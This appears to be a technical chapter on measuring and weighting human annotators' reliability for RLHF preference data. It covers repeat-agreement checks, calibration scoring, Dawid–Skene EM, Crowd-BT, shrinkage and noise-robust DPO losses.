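Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a check that needs neither an expert nor an answer key. The developer picks a random sample of pairs, shows each of them to the same annotator again, and counts how often the two labels match. On a pair the annotator guessed, the labels match half the time. On a pair the annotator judged with care, they match with probability $1 - \delta/2$, where $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. Overall,

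$$P(\text{match with self}) = \frac12 + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, an annotator who is always careful gives the same answer on 95% of repeats, and one with an effort rate of 0.8 does so on 86%. About 110 repeats are enough to tell them apart, compared with 2,800 expert checks, because the gap between them is 9 points instead of 3 and match rates near 100% vary less from sample to sample. Repeats also don't penalize annotators with unusual taste, because each answer is compared only with their own earlier one. The paper then uses these measurements to design pay contracts.

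This advantage depends heavily on $\delta$, which the paper assumes rather than measures. Its general condition is that repeats give more information per item than expert checks when $1-\delta > \bar c$. That seems likely if careful people rarely change their minds, but some evidence suggests they often do. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries. In each pair, only one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten of these people judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in only 68% of the pairs.

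If those ten people were careful throughout, $\delta$ would be 0.64, and most of the advantage would disappear:

| | Expert check, $\bar c = 0.3$ | Repeats, $\delta = 0.1$ | Repeats, $\delta = 0.64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate, $\eta = 1$ | 65% | 95% | 68% |
| Match rate, $\eta = 0.8$ | 62% | 86% | 64% |
| Items needed | 2,800 | 110 | 1,900 |

The 68% is a rough figure because a sample of 75 leaves a margin of about 11 points either way. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switches to a tie lowered the rate, which the two-way formula doesn't allow for. Personalized answers may also be unusually hard to choose between. Still, a developer should measure self-agreement among annotators known to be careful before assuming that 110 repeats are enough.

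People were more consistent when they had a strong preference. Those who had first called an answer "much better" chose it again in 74% of 46 repeats, compared with 59% of 29 repeats for "slightly better". These samples are small, so the difference could be due to chance. In response to the difference, the team dropped slight preferences from its modelling, which left 291 pairs.

The formula also assumes that someone who judged a pair carefully the first time will be careful the second time. If attention varies independently between viewings, the annotator with an effort rate of 0.8 matches their own answers only 79% of the time. Lapses would then be easier to detect, but the formula would underestimate the effort rate as 0.64. The match rate is therefore better for comparing annotators than for estimating their effort rates.

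Good design makes repeats more useful. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of how people want robots to behave, repeated the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for every participant, so nobody's score depended on receiving easier repeats. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, repeated pairs after a long delay with the answers in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals. Different annotators agreed far less with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was as low as 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Annotators can evidently be consistent in their own judgements even where they disagree with each other, although "within one point" is a lenient test on a five-point scale.

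Developers can rarely use existing data to check whether an annotator scores repeated items consistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that widely used RLHF datasets lack such items. PRISM does contain some, and its annotators gave different scores to identical answers.

### What repeats cannot catch

Repeats can't reveal a fixed shortcut such as always picking the longer answer. If A does this, A's choices will match every time, even when the order of the answers is reversed. Reversal does expose someone who always clicks on the left, since they will contradict themselves every time. If even careful annotators match only 95% of the time, a perfect score is suspicious, and a developer can check whether length or some other simple feature predicts that person's choices. With enough of A's labels, this check would make the length rule obvious.

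A consistent misreading of the instructions is harder to find. An annotator who thinks "harmless" means "polite" will prefer a courteous answer with dangerous advice to a blunt refusal every time, so a consistency check won't expose the mistake. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, warn that annotators can share a misreading, so agreement between them won't expose it either. Only comparing their labels with an outside standard, or talking to them, will reveal it.

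Memory can inflate the match rate as well. An annotator who guesses on every pair but remembers half of those guesses will match their earlier answers 75% of the time instead of 50%. A longer delay and many other pairs in between make annotators less likely to remember their answers. Distinctive prompts are easy to remember, so they make poor repeats.

### Scoring stated confidence

To measure calibration, a developer asks annotators for the probability, from 50% to 100%, that their chosen answer is right. The simplest measure subtracts a person's accuracy from their average stated confidence, so a positive score means overconfidence. B, who claims 99% and is right 90% of the time, scores +9 points. This measure comes from *LOUC* (2023), a study of people who match related items in different datasets.

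Comparing average confidence with average accuracy can hide large calibration errors. Suppose an annotator says "90% sure" on half the pairs and is right on 70% of them, and says "60% sure" on the other half and is right on 80%. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 75%, so a score based on their difference is zero, even though the annotator is right more often when less sure. Grouping the labels by stated confidence and calculating accuracy within each group reveals the problem.

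The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, scores each label separately. If $f_i$ is the stated probability of being right on label $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong, then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - o_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. An annotator who is always right and completely sure scores 0, and one who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Suppose annotator B answers ten gold questions, claims to be 99% sure each time and gets nine right. Each correct answer contributes $(0.99-1)^2 = 0.0001$ and the mistake contributes $0.99^2 = 0.9801$, so the average is 0.098. If B had said "90%" each time, each correct answer would have contributed 0.01 and the mistake 0.81, for an average of 0.090.

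For someone who always states the same confidence $f$ and has accuracy $p$, the Brier score is $(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The first term penalizes poor calibration and is zero when the person reports their true accuracy, so exaggerating confidence makes the score worse. The second term depends only on accuracy. A, who says "62%" every time and is perfectly calibrated, scores 0.236, far worse than the overconfident B and barely better than someone who admits to guessing. Developers should therefore measure calibration separately rather than treat a good Brier score as evidence of it.

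These measures all require known answers. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) uses agreement with other annotators instead. For each person and each level of confidence, it measures how often other annotators chose the same label, and adjusts the stated confidence to match. If others often disagree with B's "very sure" labels, those labels count for less. Like any measure of agreement, though, this also rewards annotators for making the same mistakes.

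Asking annotators how confident they are in each label can be worth the extra effort. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which stated confidence improved the accuracy of combined labels, and in one of them the benefit grew as mistakes became more common. Checking whether an annotator's confidence matches their accuracy takes many gold questions, though. If someone is right on 90 of the 100 labels they marked "90% sure", their true accuracy at that level could still be from about 84% to 96%, and each further level of confidence needs its own sample.

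### Annotators who change over time

Annotators may get better with practice or worse when they are tired or upset. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowdworkers on image tasks and found that their speed improved over their time on the job, while their accuracy fell by an average of only 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that workers may have stopped or taken a break when they felt tired. Annotators on fixed shifts have less freedom to do so, and comparing long chatbot answers may be more tiring than checking images.

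In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) focus mainly on distress, and propose that people who label under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If 20% of labels come from people in that state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer, the pooled preference shifts by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift. Colleagues who work under those conditions might also shift together and still agree with each other.

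This is a hypothesis, and the paper contains no data from raters. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the authors acknowledge that direct evidence about preference ranking is limited. The paper addresses fatigue only indirectly, through measures such as time on task. In their planned pilot, the authors would look for emotional language in outputs from three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly available model, so the pilot couldn't show that any rater's state caused that language.

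The proposed audit of preference data is more directly useful. With timestamps and annotator identifiers, a developer can check whether an annotator's preferences drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether colleagues' preferences drift at the same time. The analysis has to adjust for changes in topic, model version and instructions. If the drift disappears after these adjustments, the hypothesis is weaker.

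Gold questions can be used to track accuracy over time, but for a single person they reveal only large changes. If false alarms and missed drops are each held to 5%, detecting a fall in B's accuracy from 90% to 62% takes about 45 gold questions in each period, and detecting a fall to 85% takes about 940. Smaller changes are easier to detect across a group. Fifty annotators who each answer 20 gold questions in the first hour of a shift and 20 in the last would provide roughly enough data to detect an average drop of 5 points.

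### Choosing checks and repeating them

The right check depends on what the annotators are there to do.

| Task | Main check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | Gold questions with verified answers | Stated confidence, scored on the gold questions |
| House style or company policy | Gold questions from the developer's answer key | Expert review of a sample, to find misread instructions |
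| Specialist judgement on which experts mostly agree | Gold questions from expert consensus | Repeats on ordinary pairs |
| Taste, community views or public authority | Repeats, with the order reversed | Pairs of identical answers, to catch random clicking |

Gold questions and repeats are most informative together. A's 62% accuracy could mean that A is always right when careful but guesses on three-quarters of the pairs. In that case, A's repeated labels will match only 53% to 62% of the time. Or A could be carefully applying the wrong rule, and then nearly all the repeated labels will match. A careless annotator needs a reason to pay attention, while someone with the wrong rule may only need clearer instructions.

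A sensible schedule starts with a qualification test and then mixes gold questions and repeats into the work, so that annotators can't prepare for them. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, 110 repeats a week would be 11% of the work, while 110 a month would be less than 3%. Monthly checks are therefore a reasonable default for busy annotators, with at least a few days before a pair reappears. Annotator B, with 1,000 labels in all, needs as many checks as annotator A for an equally precise estimate, so checking takes up a larger share of B's work.

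The developer should also retest everyone when the instructions or the type of task change, because *A Glimpse Far into the Future* found that accuracy was steady within each type of task but differed between types. Expert review is too expensive to run on this schedule and is best kept for annotators with odd results, such as someone who gives the same answer to every repeated question but fails a third of the gold questions.

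## Turning measurements into weights

An annotator's weight should depend on how the labels are used as well as on the annotator's accuracy. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and another 60%, the first should count more than five times as much when they vote on the same pair, but only four times as much when a reward model learns from thousands of close comparisons. Errors in measuring accuracy can make careful weighting worse than no weighting, so the developer has to allow for them too.

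### Votes on a single pair

Suppose several annotators judge the same pair, one answer really is better, and nothing beforehand suggests which. Annotator $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, and the annotators make their mistakes independently. Each vote for the first answer then multiplies the odds in its favour by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and each vote for the second divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

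$$\log\frac{P(\text{first is better})}{P(\text{second is better})} = \sum_{\text{votes for first}} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;-\; \sum_{\text{votes for second}} \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

If the total is positive, the first answer is more likely to be the better one. The best rule therefore weights each annotator's vote by $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, the log-odds of that annotator being right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982) and regards independence as its only truly restrictive assumption.

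An expert who is 90% accurate has a weight of 2.20, and an annotator who is 60% accurate has a weight of 0.41. If five 60% annotators all disagree with the expert, their combined weight of 2.03 is too small to outvote the expert, who is still right with probability 54%. Six have a combined weight of 2.43, which is enough, but six such annotators are unanimous on only about 5% of pairs. A majority vote would need about 40 of them to match the expert's 90% accuracy across all pairs.

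### Many close comparisons

Training a reward model is different because the model has to learn the score gaps that many pairs have in common, and the developer doesn't need to settle which response is better in each pair. Most pairs have only one label, and many are so close that even a careful judge's choice is uncertain.

Suppose a careful judge would choose the first answer with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. An annotator whose label matches the careful judge's with probability $p$ chooses the first answer with probability

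$$p\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)+(1-p)\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)=\tfrac12+(2p-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

The annotator's errors shrink the signal by a factor of $2p-1$, while the label remains about as noisy as a coin toss. When signals are equally noisy, the best average weights each one in proportion to its strength, so the label's weight is about $2p-1$. Information grows with the square of the signal, so the label carries about $(2p-1)^2$ times as much information as one from an annotator who always matches the careful judge. By this measure, 16 labels from annotators who match the judge 60% of the time carry as much information as one label from an annotator who matches 90% of the time.

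The same reasoning gives the value of any set of weights. If annotator $a$ gives $n_a$ labels with weight $w_a$, their combined information, counted in perfect labels, is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_a n_a w_a (2p_a-1)\right)^2}{\sum_a n_a w_a^2}.$$

In the running example, A gave 10,000 labels at 62% accuracy and B gave 1,000 at 90%.

| Weighting | Weight of A's label | Weight of B's label | A's share of total weight | Information, in perfect labels |
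|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every label equal | 1 | 1 | 91% | 931 |
| $2p-1$ | 0.24 | 0.80 | 75% | 1,216 |
| $\log(p/(1-p))$ | 0.49 | 2.20 | 69% | 1,191 |
| A and B equal overall | 1 | 10 | 50% | 983 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0% | 640 |

With the $2p-1$ weights, A keeps 75% of the total weight, although B's 1,000 labels carry slightly more information (640 against 576). Removing A would be considerably worse than not weighting. Giving A and B equal total weight is only slightly better than not weighting, because it gives B too much weight. Using log-odds instead of $2p-1$ makes little difference here.

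These figures assume that A's errors are random. No single weight for A could remove a consistent mistake, such as always picking the longer answer.

### Estimating accuracy from the votes

Without gold questions, a developer can estimate annotators' accuracy from their votes. Dawid and Skene's method does this with expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step uses the current accuracy estimates to calculate the probability that each possible answer is correct. The M-step uses those probabilities to re-estimate how often each annotator was right. The steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

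Suppose annotators C, D and E each label the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 45 pairs, C disagrees with the other two on 13, and D and E each disagree with the other two on 21. If the majority is always right, C is 87% accurate and D and E are each 79% accurate.

The E-step turns these accuracies into odds. C's odds of being right are $0.87/0.13 = 6.7$, and D's and E's are each $0.79/0.21 = 3.8$. Where C disagrees with the other two, the odds favour the majority by $3.8^2/6.7 = 2.1$ to 1, a probability of 68%. The M-step then gives C partial credit for those pairs and treats the rest the same way. After one round, C's accuracy is 85% and D's and E's are each 74%. After many rounds, the estimates settle at 90% for C and 70% for D and E.

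| Votes | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right, first round | Probability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 45 | 99% | 98% |
| C alone | 13 | 68% | 38% |
| D alone | 21 | 87% | 90% |
| E alone | 21 | 87% | 90% |

EM has overturned the majority on the 13 pairs where C disagreed with both D and E. This is possible because C agrees with each of them on 66% of pairs, while they agree with each other on only 58%. If errors are independent, that pattern means C is the most accurate. Comparing annotators with the majority vote had overstated the accuracy of D and E, because each of them helped to form that majority.

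This example gives each annotator one accuracy. Dawid and Skene's full model uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often an annotator gives each label for each correct answer. With two options, the matrix has one accuracy for pairs where the first answer is better and another for pairs where the second is, so it can detect an annotator who tends to pick the first answer. Adding a "tie" option raises the number of free values per annotator from two to six. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, warn that the full model often overfits small datasets.

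The starting point also matters, because EM can converge to a local optimum. A common choice is to start from a majority vote. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) reports better results when EM starts from a separate statistical estimate of the confusion matrices than when it starts from random values. Li and Yu propose a simpler alternative to EM that repeatedly updates the weights in a majority vote. In their experiments it was at least as accurate as the leading methods and about a hundred times faster.

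### Linking pairs through their scores

Dawid and Skene's method treats each pair as a separate question. Comparisons contain more structure than that, because an answer that beats a strong rival should also beat a weak one. Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013, exploits this by estimating the scores and each annotator's accuracy together. For annotator $k$ and a score gap $\Delta s$ between two answers,

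$$P_k(\text{first preferred}) = p_k\,\sigma(\Delta s) + (1-p_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta s) = \tfrac12 + (2p_k-1)\left(\sigma(\Delta s)-\tfrac12\right).$$

The $2p-1$ factor appears again here, as part of the model. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) uses $\eta$ for the annotator's accuracy, not effort rate. The paper also describes how Crowd-BT handles sparse comparisons by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, with a perfect annotator as judge. This links all the items and prevents an answer's score from becoming infinite when it has won its only comparison.

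The other common approach multiplies the score gap by an annotator-specific rationality parameter $\beta_k$, so the probability becomes $\sigma(\beta_k\,\Delta s)$. The error rate then falls toward zero as the gap grows, as it would for someone who pays attention but misses fine distinctions. In Crowd-BT, by contrast, an 80% annotator gets at least a fifth of even the most obvious pairs wrong, as an inattentive person might.

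| Score gap | Chance of choosing the better answer, Crowd-BT with $p=0.8$ | Rationality model with $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 62% |
| 4 | 79% | 88% |
| 8 | 80% | 98% |

The models make almost the same predictions for close pairs but very different ones for obvious pairs. Easy gold questions therefore measure the kind of error that Crowd-BT models, but provide little information about $\beta$. A developer has to test annotators on close pairs to learn how well they judge them.

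The rationality parameter also works as a weight. In training, a label's effect on the score gap is proportional to $\beta_k$, so someone with a value near zero has almost no influence. Liu and colleagues show that a comparison is most informative when its outcome is uncertain. With $\beta_k$ added to their formula, each label's information about the gap is $\beta_k^2\,\sigma(\beta_k\Delta s)\,[1-\sigma(\beta_k\Delta s)]$, which is proportional to $\beta_k^2$ on close pairs. A single weight can't describe someone who is reliable only on some prompts, so some newer models let $\beta$ vary with the type of prompt.

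### Why annotators must overlap

All these methods learn about annotators by comparing them. If annotator A labels only cookery prompts and annotator B labels only tax law prompts, A's inconsistent labels could mean that A is careless or that the cookery answers are nearly equal in quality. The rationality model's predictions depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the score gap, so they stay the same if we halve A's $\beta$ and double every cookery gap.

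Labels from two annotators on the same pairs still aren't enough to estimate each annotator's accuracy if each pair is a separate question. If they agree on 58% of pairs, one could be 90% accurate and the other 60%, or both could be 70% accurate. With three annotators, as in the EM example, the three agreement rates are enough to estimate all three accuracies.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which the labels determine the scores and the rationality parameters in the rationality model, except for an overall scale and sign. The comparisons must link all the items into one network. The annotators must also form a network, in which neighbours have both judged at least one pair of items with different scores. Not everyone has to label every pair, so a modest common batch can connect a large workforce.

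A reward model can partly make up for missing overlap. It uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training it on A's labels also changes its scores for answers that only B has judged. Hosseini and colleagues note that sharing parameters helps the optimization but doesn't guarantee a unique solution.

### When the majority is wrong

Overlap doesn't help when annotators share a mistake. If A and nine others always pick the longer answer and B labels the same pairs, EM would estimate the ten's accuracy at nearly 100% and B's at about 60%, the rate at which B agrees with them. Their true accuracies are 62% for the ten and 90% for B. Because the ten always vote alike, they should count as one vote with a weight of 0.49, against B's 2.20. With EM's estimates, they would instead outvote B on every pair where they disagree.

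Annotators can mislead EM even without a common habit, if most of them are wrong more often than right. In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) simulated three annotators who answered the same multiple-choice questions, one with 90% accuracy and two with 10%. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, the two poor annotators would agree with each other on 82% of questions and with the good one on only 18%. EM would therefore rate the two poor annotators as the reliable ones. Across five question sets, models trained on Dawid–Skene labels were less accurate than models trained on the raw labels. On PIQA, accuracy was 35% with Dawid–Skene labels and 48% with raw labels.

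An accuracy of 10% on a two-way choice is extreme, so the simulation exaggerates the danger from annotators who are merely careless. The danger from shared habits is more realistic. Gold questions that expose the habit are the best protection, because the developer can hold the correct answers to these questions fixed during EM instead of letting the majority decide them.

### Shrinking uncertain estimates

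Small samples produce extreme estimates, and the log-odds formula makes them more extreme. An annotator who answers all of five gold questions correctly has a measured accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich suggest using $\hat p-\tfrac12$, where $\hat p$ is measured accuracy. This weight stays finite, and because it is half of $2\hat p-1$, it gives the same relative weights as that formula. However, it can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert in a large group.

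Shrinkage deals with the problem more directly, by pulling each estimate towards the average for the workforce. Suppose earlier annotators averaged 70%, and the developer treats this as equivalent to 7 correct answers and 3 wrong ones for each new person. In statistical terms, this is a Beta(7,3) prior. After $k$ correct answers to $m$ gold questions, the estimate is

$$\hat p_{\text{shrunk}} = \frac{7+k}{10+m}.$$

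Scores can be shrunk toward 70% by adding ten imaginary answers, seven of them correct, to each annotator's record. An annotator with 8 correct out of 10 then drops from 80% to $15/20 = 75\%$, while one with 780 out of 1,000 barely moves, from 78% to $787/1{,}010 = 77.9\%$. The second annotator now ranks higher, which is sensible because ten questions are weak evidence. An annotator with a perfect ten gets 85% and a log-odds weight of 1.73 instead of an infinite one.

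The prior should be stronger when annotators' true accuracies vary less. If past annotators all had accuracies between 68% and 72%, a new annotator's score of 90% on ten questions is probably luck, and a prior worth several hundred questions would be more suitable. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) applies the same approach to comparisons by combining a Bayesian version of the Bradley–Terry model with an estimate of each rater's quality.

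### When equal weights do better

Suppose every annotator is 75% accurate and labels the same number of close pairs, but the developer doesn't know they are equally accurate and tests each one on ten gold questions. Their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Weighting each annotator by $2\hat p-1$, where $\hat p$ is their score, would then lose about 23% of the information that equal weights would preserve. With 100 gold questions each, the loss falls to about 3%.

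Weighting helps only if the real differences between annotators are large enough to outweigh this noise. If average accuracy is 75%, weighting breaks even when the standard deviation in true accuracy is about 12 percentage points with ten gold questions, or about 4 with a hundred. Shrinkage makes weighting safer because it gives everyone nearly the same weight when there is little evidence.

Economists faced this problem when they combined forecasts. *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) proposed giving more weight to forecasts with smaller past errors. In practice, a simple average often did as well or better, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes this result to errors in the estimated weights. When the ideal weights are nearly equal, estimating them adds more error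 than it removes.

This doesn't justify leaving the standard training loss unchanged, because a simple average of forecasts weights every forecaster equally, while the standard loss gives A ten times as much influence as B. Annotators can also differ from each other much more than professional forecasters with similar data do.

Roger Cooke's classical model, published in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), is the best-known method for weighting experts by performance. Experts first answer questions from their field whose answers the analyst already knows. For each quantity, they give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The method scores each expert's calibration by testing whether the true values fall inside these ranges as often as they should. To set the expert's weight, it multiplies this score by a score for how narrow the ranges are, but experts whose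 calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight.

Early comparisons tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, so critics questioned whether the weights worked on new questions. In a 2008 comment on the method, Robert Clemen held out one question at a time in 14 studies and found no clear advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test was biased, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for the test on that question. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, held out larger groups of questions and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. This is fairly strong support, but Cooke invented the method, and the tests still used questions with known answers, which may differ from the ones the experts were hired to answer.

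Cooke's emphasis on calibration doesn't transfer well to preference labels. B, who is accurate but overconfident, would fail a long enough calibration test and could be given zero weight, while A, who is less accurate but perfectly calibrated, would pass. For two-way choices, it makes more sense to base the weight on accuracy and correct the stated confidence separately. The more useful lesson from Cooke is to test weights on gold questions that weren't used to set them.

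### Learning expertise along with the model

*REALM* avoids a separate measurement stage. It fine-tunes a language model on labels from several annotators and estimates each one's expertise during training, without any gold labels. Its central assumption is that an annotator either answers as the model would or guesses. If $P_\theta(y\mid Q)$ is the model's probability for answer $y$ to question $Q$, and there are $K$ possible answers, then annotator $i$ gives label $y$ with probability

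$$\beta_i\,P_\theta(y\mid Q)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ runs from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for none, so it resembles an effort rate more than the rationality parameter. Each label's pull on the model is its ordinary pull multiplied by

$$\frac{\beta_i P_\theta(y\mid Q)}{\beta_i P_\theta(y\mid Q)+(1-\beta_i)/K},$$

which is the probability that the annotator wasn't guessing. On a two-way choice with $\beta_i=0.8$, a label to which the model gives a 95% probability keeps 88% of its pull, while one to which it gives 5% keeps only 29%. This counteracts the tendency of ordinary training to react most strongly to labels that contradict the model. The risk is that the model also discounts good labels when it is confidently wrong.

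The main tests used real crowdworkers' labels for personal attacks, toxicity and the sentiment of film reviews. *REALM* produced the most accurate model in all 12 combinations of dataset, model size and number of labels per item, beating the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. With one label per item on the personal-attack data, the smaller model scored 92.4% with *REALM* and 84.7% with ordinary training. The team had selected the annotators who agreed most and least with the accepted labels, so a normal workforce would probably show smaller gains. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were similar in quality, *REALM* made no meaningful difference.

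Tests with simulated annotators show how well the method estimates expertise. On four datasets with three or more options, annotators with 90% accuracy received estimates between 0.81 and 0.99, and those with 10% accuracy received estimates between 0 and 0.26. On PIQA, the only simulated dataset with two options, estimates for the 90% annotators fell to between 0.28 and 0.44, though they still ranked above the others. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that answering is hardest to tell apart from guessing when there are only two options.

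Part of the shortfall comes from how $\beta$ is defined. Guessing on a two-way choice is right half the time, so 90% accuracy corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.8. The short training run may explain more of the shortfall, because the model's own mistakes would also lower the estimates. Training on PIQA covered less than one pass through the data, and the middle-sized model answered about 66% of test questions correctly. An annotator with 90% accuracy would agree with such a model only about 63% of the time, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.25.

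Poor estimates didn't necessarily produce poor models. With one 90% annotator and two 10% annotators on PIQA, the largest model scored 76% with *REALM* and 26% with ordinary training. But the method was fragile. The middle-sized model's score fell from 65% to 44%, below chance, when the number of 10% annotators rose from two to nine. PIQA also needed a much higher learning rate for the expertise values than most other datasets. *REALM* also outperformed ordinary training on real two-option data, so its problem with binary labels isn't universal. Still, preference labels are binary, the largest model had only 780 million parameters, and the experiments tested classification, not reward modelling. A developer could use the estimates to rank annotators, but shouldn't read them as accuracies. RE-PO and RGPO, two recent methods for training language models, estimate reliability directly from preference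 labels.

### Negative weights

*REALM* can reduce an annotator's influence to zero but no further. The log-odds formula gives a negative weight when accuracy is below 50%, so the vote of someone who is right 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39 and counts as evidence for the other answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* applies negative weights to reward learning by replacing the rationality parameter with a trust value that can be positive, zero or negative. It learns this value together with the reward model. If an annotator's labels tend to agree with the reward model's current scores, training raises the annotator's trust value. If they consistently disagree, the value becomes negative and the model learns from the reverse of each label.

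The model predicts exactly the same labels if every score and every trust value changes sign, so three good annotators and one who is always wrong look the same as three who are always wrong and one who is good. The method resolves this ambiguity by starting with all scores at zero and all trust values equal. The first update is then roughly a majority vote, and later updates build on it.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this in simulations with 200 random starts. When three of the four experts were reliable and the other was random or systematically wrong, the method found the correct direction every time. When one was reliable and three were systematically wrong, it never did. With a reliable majority, starting from large random scores instead of zero cut the success rate to between 18% and 36%. In a larger test with ten experts, the method succeeded about 99% of the time if reliable experts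 outnumbered adversarial ones. It gave little trust, rather than negative trust, to an expert who reversed answers only some of the time, which is sensible because those labels are not consistently right or wrong.

These experts were computer programs that compared movements in simple simulations or simulated robot tasks. People are seldom wrong on purpose, but they can misread a scale or an interface and reverse every answer. A low score on a few gold questions is not enough evidence of a reversal, since an annotator who guesses will get three or fewer out of ten right 17% of the time. The developer should collect more gold answers and ask the annotator what happened before reversing any labels. Gold questions also show which direction is correct without relying on the majority. They can't justify a negative weight on questions of taste or values, where reversing a dissenter's labels would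 record the opposite of what that person wants.

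## Applying the weights in training

After estimating each annotator's accuracy, a developer has to decide how the weights affect the training loss. A low weight can make a label count for less, make it less certain, or switch it to the other answer. These options affect the model differently, even when they use the same accuracy estimate.

### Scaling, softening and reversing

Let $m$ be the probability that the model being trained currently gives to the annotator's choice. An ordinary label adds $-\log m$ to the loss and pulls the score gap towards that choice with strength $1-m$. The same formulas apply to reward models and DPO.

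Scaling multiplies the label's loss by a weight $w$, so the pull becomes $w(1-m)$. Softening replaces the certain label with a target probability. If the annotator is wrong at a rate of $\varepsilon = 1-p$, the loss is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log m-\varepsilon\log(1-m),$$

and the pull is $(1-\varepsilon)-m$, the distance between the target and the model's current probability. Reversing a label changes its loss to $-\log(1-m)$ and its pull to $-m$. The minus sign means that the label now pulls towards the answer the annotator rejected.

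For a label from annotator A, who is right 62% of the time, the pulls are:

| Treatment of A's label | Model gives the label 20% | Model gives it 50% | Model gives it 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Scaled by $2p-1 = 0.24$ | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Softened to 62% | 0.42 | 0.12 | −0.33 |
| Reversed | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.95 |

Scaling by $2p-1$ and softening to 62% have exactly the same effect when the model is undecided, but their effects differ as the model becomes confident in the label. A scaled label keeps raising the model's confidence weakly, whereas a softened label stops raising it at 62% and lowers it if it goes higher.

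Reversing the labels suits an annotator who is usually wrong. A negative weight works for combining votes on a single pair, but it is dangerous in the training loss because the pull becomes $-|w|(1-m)$. This pull grows as the model moves away from the original label, so the score gap can widen without limit. With a reversed label, the pull fades to zero as the model moves in that direction.

### Correcting for a known error rate

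Softening the labels can overcorrect, because annotator mistakes already shrink the gap the model learns between a better answer and a worse one. Suppose the model only has to learn this gap, and all the labels come from A. Ordinary training learns a gap of 0.49, because 62% of the labels favour the better answer. Softening every label to 62% lowers the average target to 53% ($0.62^2+0.38^2$), which shrinks the gap further, to 0.12.

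Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias by subtracting the loss of the reversed label instead of adding it. If $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}$ the loss with the two answers swapped, their method, rDPO, uses

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

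The pull is $1-m+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. A's correct labels act like a target of 258% for the better answer and the wrong labels like a target of −158%, which average to 100%. The average loss is the same as it would be with clean labels.

The correction adds noise. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the bound on the model's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.25 for B and 4.2 for A. Since error falls with the square root of the number of labels, offsetting that factor takes about 17 of A's labels for each perfect one, the same ratio that $(2p-1)^2$ gives. The pull for a 90% annotator also stays above 0.125 even when the model already agrees completely with the label, so training keeps pushing the network toward a label it has already memorized. The developer also has to know $\varepsilon$ or find a value by trial and error.

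Chowdhury and colleagues report that rDPO withstood added noise better than DPO or softened DPO, on film-review sentiment and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports less favourable results from reversing 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Both corrections slowed the decline, but performance still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. The paper concludes that a single correction for the whole dataset is not enough. Some decline was inevitable, though, because at a 30% noise rate each label carries only 16% of the information in a clean one.

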